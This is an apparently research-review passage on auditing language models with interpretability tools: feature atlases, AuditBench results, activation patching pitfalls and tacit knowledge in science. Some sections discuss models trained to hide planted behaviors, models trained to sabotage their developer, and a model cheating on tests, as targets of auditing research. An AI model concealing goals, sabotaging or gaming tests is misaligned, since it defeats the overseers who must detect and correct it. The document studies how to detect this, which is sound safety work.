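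In these audits, Anthropic researchers examined the company's models with its own tools, and they could consult the people who had built them. The audits show that producers of feature catalogs find features useful enough to include in their work, but not whether an outside auditor could use the same catalog without help. They also include no comparison with equally skilled auditors who lacked the catalog.

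Every new model may need a new catalog, which is an obstacle for outsiders. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) instead uses one shared set of features for a panel of models. An auditor who finds a difference in the models' behavior can link it to features in this atlas, read their descriptions and examples, and test them by intervention. If the features keep the same meaning across models, the auditor could reuse what they learned from one audit in the next. They would have to check this, because the role of feature 30277 changed when researchers trained the same model further.

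### Planted behaviors and natural ones

In all the auditing games, the planted behaviors may be easier to find than behaviors that arise in ordinary training. In the first game, a small set of documents fully explained the model's behavior, and Anthropic concedes that real models may have no such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a related problem with AuditBench, citing a finding by Minder and colleagues that the kind of narrow training used to plant behaviors changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activity. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be spread more widely.

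Variation within AuditBench supports the objection. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded on 51.3 percent of runs with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training, but on 22.2 percent with models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger secrecy training. On this harder group, agents did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved their success rate by more than 2.1 points. If natural faults resemble those in the harder models, agents would probably gain very little from the current SAE tool.

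Planting a fault may also make it harder to find with a catalog, though. Most of these SAEs were trained on a model or text that did not contain the planted idea, so their training gave no incentive to learn a feature for it. A fault that arises in ordinary training may draw on concepts that are common in the SAE's training data, such as flattery. Nobody has compared the two cases, for instance by giving investigators an SAE trained on the finished model and asking them to find both planted and natural faults.

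Auditors have found at least one natural fault by examining a model's internals. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered, and often before it had read any plausible clue in the question. The auditors guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. A natural fault can therefore also have a compact cause in the training data, but the auditors again needed the data to confirm it.

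This example can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many other faults the auditors missed. Researchers can count failures only for behaviors they planted. They can also count false alarms if some of the models have no planted behavior. AuditBench does not measure false alarms, since an agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included such controls when they tested Anthropic's own auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior, so the test was easier than the games in which models did hide it.

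## What skilled interpretability researchers know that the artifacts leave out

The agents in AuditBench saw a feature for programming contests but did not think to check whether the model cheated on tests, as an experienced researcher might have. In guides, essays and videos, researchers have described many of the judgments they make when they build or read an artifact. Most of these accounts are self-reports, but they are specific enough to show which judgments people have since written down or automated.

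### Choosing the behavior and the contrast

Activation patching compares a model's activity on two prompts, and the researcher's choice of prompts affects which parts of the model it reveals. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying activity from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model stores the language of the prompt. Copying it from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts deal with the landmark. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows which parts determine the fact the model recalls about the landmark. A part that does the same thing in both runs will not show up, even if the answer depends on it.

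In the indirect-object task, a poorly chosen contrast can hide half of the mechanism. The right continuation of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary", the second name. If Mary gives the milk instead, the answer becomes "John", the first name. If the sentence also begins "Mary and John", the answer is still "John", but it is now the second name, as "Mary" was in the original. Patching between the original and this last version can find heads that carry the name, but not heads that carry only its position. Wang and colleagues found that the position signal had the larger effect, so a researcher who used only this contrast would miss the more important signal.

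Beginners find this kind of design hard. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the *logit lens*, a technique that shows which tokens a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of interesting behavior on their own prompts. One student wrote a list of male and female job titles ending in "pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly before the last layer, where the top prediction became "co", presumably for "copilot". But the student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model from this.

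The students had little trouble asking questions or writing single prompts but struggled to turn them into general experiments. The logit lens works best when the continuation is one predictable token. A prompt that ends at a sentence boundary leads the model to predict punctuation, and a stray space at the end changes the prediction. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher can use a patch with no effect to revise the experiment, but a learner can't distinguish that result from a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

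Much of this is now written down. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide lists contrasts for the indirect-object sentence and the property each one traces, and recommends narrow contrasts for exploring and broad ones for confirming a circuit. For reward models, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) takes its contrasts from preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. But two such answers usually differ in many ways, so these pairs don't isolate one property as the Louvre prompt does, and someone still has to decide which property matters.

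### Recognizing a hidden backup

A researcher can patch in two directions. *Noising* copies activity from the altered prompt into the original run and shows which parts the model needs to keep its answer. *Denoising* copies activity from the original prompt into the altered run and shows which parts are enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods are not symmetric.

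Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a neuron detects both words together. Noising either word breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still wrong. If instead two heads can each supply an answer alone, noising one has no effect because the other still works, so both look irrelevant. Denoising either one restores the answer, so a researcher who suspects a backup should try denoising.

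When a head is removed, backup heads usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70 percent of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that adds 10 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 3. An experienced reader knows that a modest effect like this can come from an important head.

This knowledge is recent. In 2022, Wang and colleagues were surprised that removing all three name-mover heads did so little harm, and two years later a guide included the explanation as a standard warning. A program can also run patching in both directions by default, and the *reward-lens* documentation includes a table of when to use each kind. But there is no agreed way to handle heads that work against the right answer, and leaving them out can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved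 problem, so experts don't have a solution that the documents omit.

The choice of ablation affects scores, as it did for the indirect-object circuit, and small changes in settings can matter too. Meng and colleagues traced facts by adding noise to the subject's name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that with slightly less noise, the model could still recover the right answer. A newcomer who copied the method with a lower noise level might find nothing to trace. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise, so this practical knowledge is now written down.

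According to Michael Hanna, a co-author of Circuit Tracer, the right causal experiment can vary widely between research questions, and the lack of a standard procedure has slowed adoption outside the field. Someone who has read a guide to every kind of patching may still not know which kind suits their question.

### Distrusting numbers and labels

A researcher also has to choose how to measure the effect of a patch. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so a plot of probabilities can make one head look decisive when many contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, but it can also mislead. An altered prompt usually makes the wrong answer very likely, so a patch that only damages the model, pushing all answers toward equal probability, makes the wrong answer less likely and improves the logit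 difference. They therefore advise checking each answer separately and computing several measures. Software can do that, but when the measures disagree, they base their advice on the one they "personally trust" most.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young for researchers to know which measures track what they care about, and that careful measurement of the wrong quantity only looks rigorous. In their own group's work on training feature dictionaries, for example, summary statistics made a new penalty called tanh regularization look promising. The researchers did not discover that the statistics had misled them until they inspected the features.

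Olah and Jermyn look for a *signal of structure*, a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measuring method. Their model case is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. Nobody needed a significance test to see that a microscope lens could not have produced such a pattern. But some images meant to show which pixels a classifier used look highly structured mainly because the original photograph was. To recognize a signal of structure, a researcher has to know every other place the structure could have come from, and the definition doesn't provide that knowledge. Olah and Jermyn also admit that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

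Labels deserve the same suspicion. Ameisen and colleagues found the mistakes in their labels for addition features only by testing every sum. Programs can now do part of this checking by scoring labels against new texts, but a high score doesn't show that a label describes what the feature does in a particular graph. A researcher still has to decide which labels an argument depends on and test those.

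Automation is further along for merging features into supernodes. In two graphs about capitals, the program described in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* produced groups that were easier to interpret than those from purely geometric clustering. Language models can group features too. Most of these successes are on the kind of question that researchers had already analyzed by hand, where the right groups are fairly obvious.

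Neuronpedia's resources for newcomers include *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part video series in which researchers read graphs aloud. A viewer can see which node an expert clicks next and hear why, neither of which a finished diagram shows. But the expert can't see what the viewer has misunderstood, so a video lacks the advantage that made group A's advice so useful to group B.

### Deciding when to give up

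Neel Nanda's essay *My research process* covers decisions that no guide to patching settles, such as which odd result to pursue and when to drop an idea. He calls the ability to make them *research taste* and denies that it is innate or mystical. In his account, it combines gut feeling, technical knowledge, a sense of which problems matter and enough conviction to continue after setbacks. When he doubts an attractive hypothesis, he feels a kind of instability, so he tries to find the flaw causing it, works out what that flaw would predict and designs an experiment to check.

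Nanda also warns that researchers generally become confident before their intuitions become accurate. A companion essay in the same series adds that too little skepticism feels like ordinary research. If so, a researcher's confidence in a circuit is no evidence that they have the skill to judge it. Nanda says his own intuitive recommendations have a "decent hit rate" but gives no figures.

Nanda expects research taste to develop slowly because feedback is slow. An experiment may give a result within hours, but learning whether a project was worth starting can take months. A mentor shortens the wait by judging the decision at once. Nanda advises students to predict a mentor's answer before asking, and to find out why when they are wrong. He recommends the same exercise with published papers, but warns beginners not to assume that every choice in a paper was made for a good reason.

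Knowing when to give up is further from being a written procedure than any other skill described here. Nanda can write instructions for practicing it, but they don't specify whether to abandon a particular hypothesis.

### What happened when laboratories copied a laser

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have *tacit knowledge*, abilities that they use but do not put into words. Tacit knowledge is close to Ryle's knowing how. Sociologists have studied laboratories to learn whether such knowledge stops others from repeating a result.

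The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. Even with this contact, first attempts often failed.

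In *Physics Today*'s Q&A (2021), Collins describes a laser circuit diagram that correctly showed the connection between a capacitor and the top electrode but didn't indicate that the wire's length mattered. People who worked only from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire so long that its inductance kept the laser from working. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

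In a later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or has not been" set out in words or diagrams. He distinguished five kinds. The interpretability examples in the table are not his.

| Kind | What keeps it out of documents | Possible example in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
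| Concealed | The author keeps it back or has no room for it | Prompts that the researchers tried and dropped |
| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't realize that the reader needs it | A space at the end of a prompt changes the answer |
| Ostensive | Pointing conveys it and words do not | Which part of a crowded graph to look at first |
| Unrecognized | The author does it without knowing that it matters | Averaging over similar sentences hid the repetition of "Mary" |
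| Uncognizable | People have the ability without knowing how they do it | The feeling that an experiment is clean |

Ostensive knowledge has to be shown, and people may never be able to explain uncognizable knowledge, although Collins notes that philosophers disagree about that. Scientists can eventually publish concealed, mismatched and unrecognized knowledge, or build it into a machine that needs no special skill to run. Researchers did this within a few years for most of what Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Practitioners' accounts contain much more knowledge that people had not yet shared than knowledge that cannot be put into words, which is the kind Naur's claim requires.

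The same paper describes attempts to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. For about 20 years, no laboratory outside Moscow came close to the best values. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after visiting Moscow and twice hosting a Moscow scientist. The group's leader told Collins that the group had mainly learned patience. They would have accepted a reading after a morning's work, while their visitor kept making tiny changes for days.

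The Glasgow group had reasons to persist that an interpretability researcher often lacks. They trusted their colleague, so they believed the high value was there to find. Mistakes in their experiment also tended to lower the result, so a high reading was convincing. In interpretability, mistakes can make a result look better, as when the isolated indirect-object circuit outperformed the full model. There may also be no compact explanation to find, in which case more patience would waste time.

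### What exercises and mentors teach

Newcomers can learn the technical skills from public exercises. Heimersheim and Nanda refer readers to ARENA, an online curriculum with a chapter on interpreting transformers and a section on patching. Barez and colleagues released notebooks with worked examples that reproduce key findings, so readers can build intuition by running them. Neuronpedia lists a program by Zach Goldfine that helps people replicate interpretability papers. Because the answer is already known, replication gives quick feedback but little practice in choosing a question.

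Nanda makes a similar distinction in *How I think about my research process*. He recommends ARENA for technical skills, but he thinks people learn to decide what to do next best by trying things, making predictions and seeing which were right. Mentors, he says, can speed this up considerably.

Lincroft and colleagues tested what beginners knew after using PatchLens, their teaching tool, which lets users patch a model by dragging one activation onto another. They assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches the transformer architecture. The PatchLens group answered 7.4 of 13 questions correctly on average and the other group 8.7, but the difference was too uncertain to show that either tool taught more. Without a test beforehand, the study could not measure how much anyone had learned.

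The groups differed more in what they did. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used the other tool. Several invented their own versions of the tutorial's experiments. But the questions covered how language models produce text, not how to design a patching experiment or judge its result, so the study doesn't show whether practice with patching teaches any of the skills that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

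Nanda's exercise of predicting a mentor's answers could be used to measure this knowledge. A program could record each student's predictions about which experiment to run or which label to distrust, and check whether they improve. Mentors can be wrong, so some of the questions should have answers that later experiments have settled.

### Missing skill or a faulty artifact

All this assumes that readers fail because they lack skill. They may fail because the artifact is incomplete or wrong, and more skill in reading it would not fix that. The indirect-object circuit supports this explanation, since the label "negative name mover" was misleading outside that task and the written algorithm did not cover sentences that repeat both names.

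The laser study does not rule this explanation out either. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Builders who failed with such articles may have lacked facts that the authors had deliberately left out. The experts were also wrong about some things. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory tried to follow the equations and could not overcome the difficulties, while an American laboratory succeeded with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

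Other evidence suggests that using these artifacts takes skill. In AuditBench, agents had relevant features and clear plain-English summaries but still drew the wrong conclusion. The artifact contained enough for a judge to recognize the answer, but the judge already knew it, so that success doesn't demonstrate skill.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the artifact and the reader independently. Researchers can compile a known program into a small transformer and draw a diagram of it that they know to be complete. They can then make a faulty copy by removing some connections and mislabeling a head. Half of the readers would be experienced circuit researchers who had never seen this network, and the other half would be programmers new to interpretability. Each reader would get one of the two diagrams at random and predict the network's output on new inputs without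 being able to run it. Suppose that people with no diagram get 60 percent right. In their pure forms, the explanations predict these invented scores:

| Reader | Explanation | Faulty diagram | Complete diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Skill is missing | 60% | 60% |
| Expert | Skill is missing | 80% | 80% |
| Newcomer | The diagram is at fault | 60% | 80% |
| Expert | The diagram is at fault | 60% | 80% |

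If only experts with the complete diagram predicted a network's behavior well, readers would need both expertise and the diagram. Experts without a diagram should form their own control group, because expertise alone may improve their predictions.

A second round would let everyone run and patch the network. Experts might then repair the faulty diagram, as Nainani and colleagues did when they found the connections missing from the indirect-object circuit. If so, they would be using their skill to make up for what the diagram lacked, which a test without access to the network cannot reveal.

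If newcomers still did worse than experts with a complete diagram, researchers could give some newcomers a written guide and others the same number of hours with an experienced colleague. If the guide closed the gap, the missing skill would be something nobody had yet told them. If only the colleague closed it, documents might be unable to convey the skill, or the guide might be bad. Researchers could record what the colleague said, add it to the guide and test it on new readers, which would help to tell which explanation was right.
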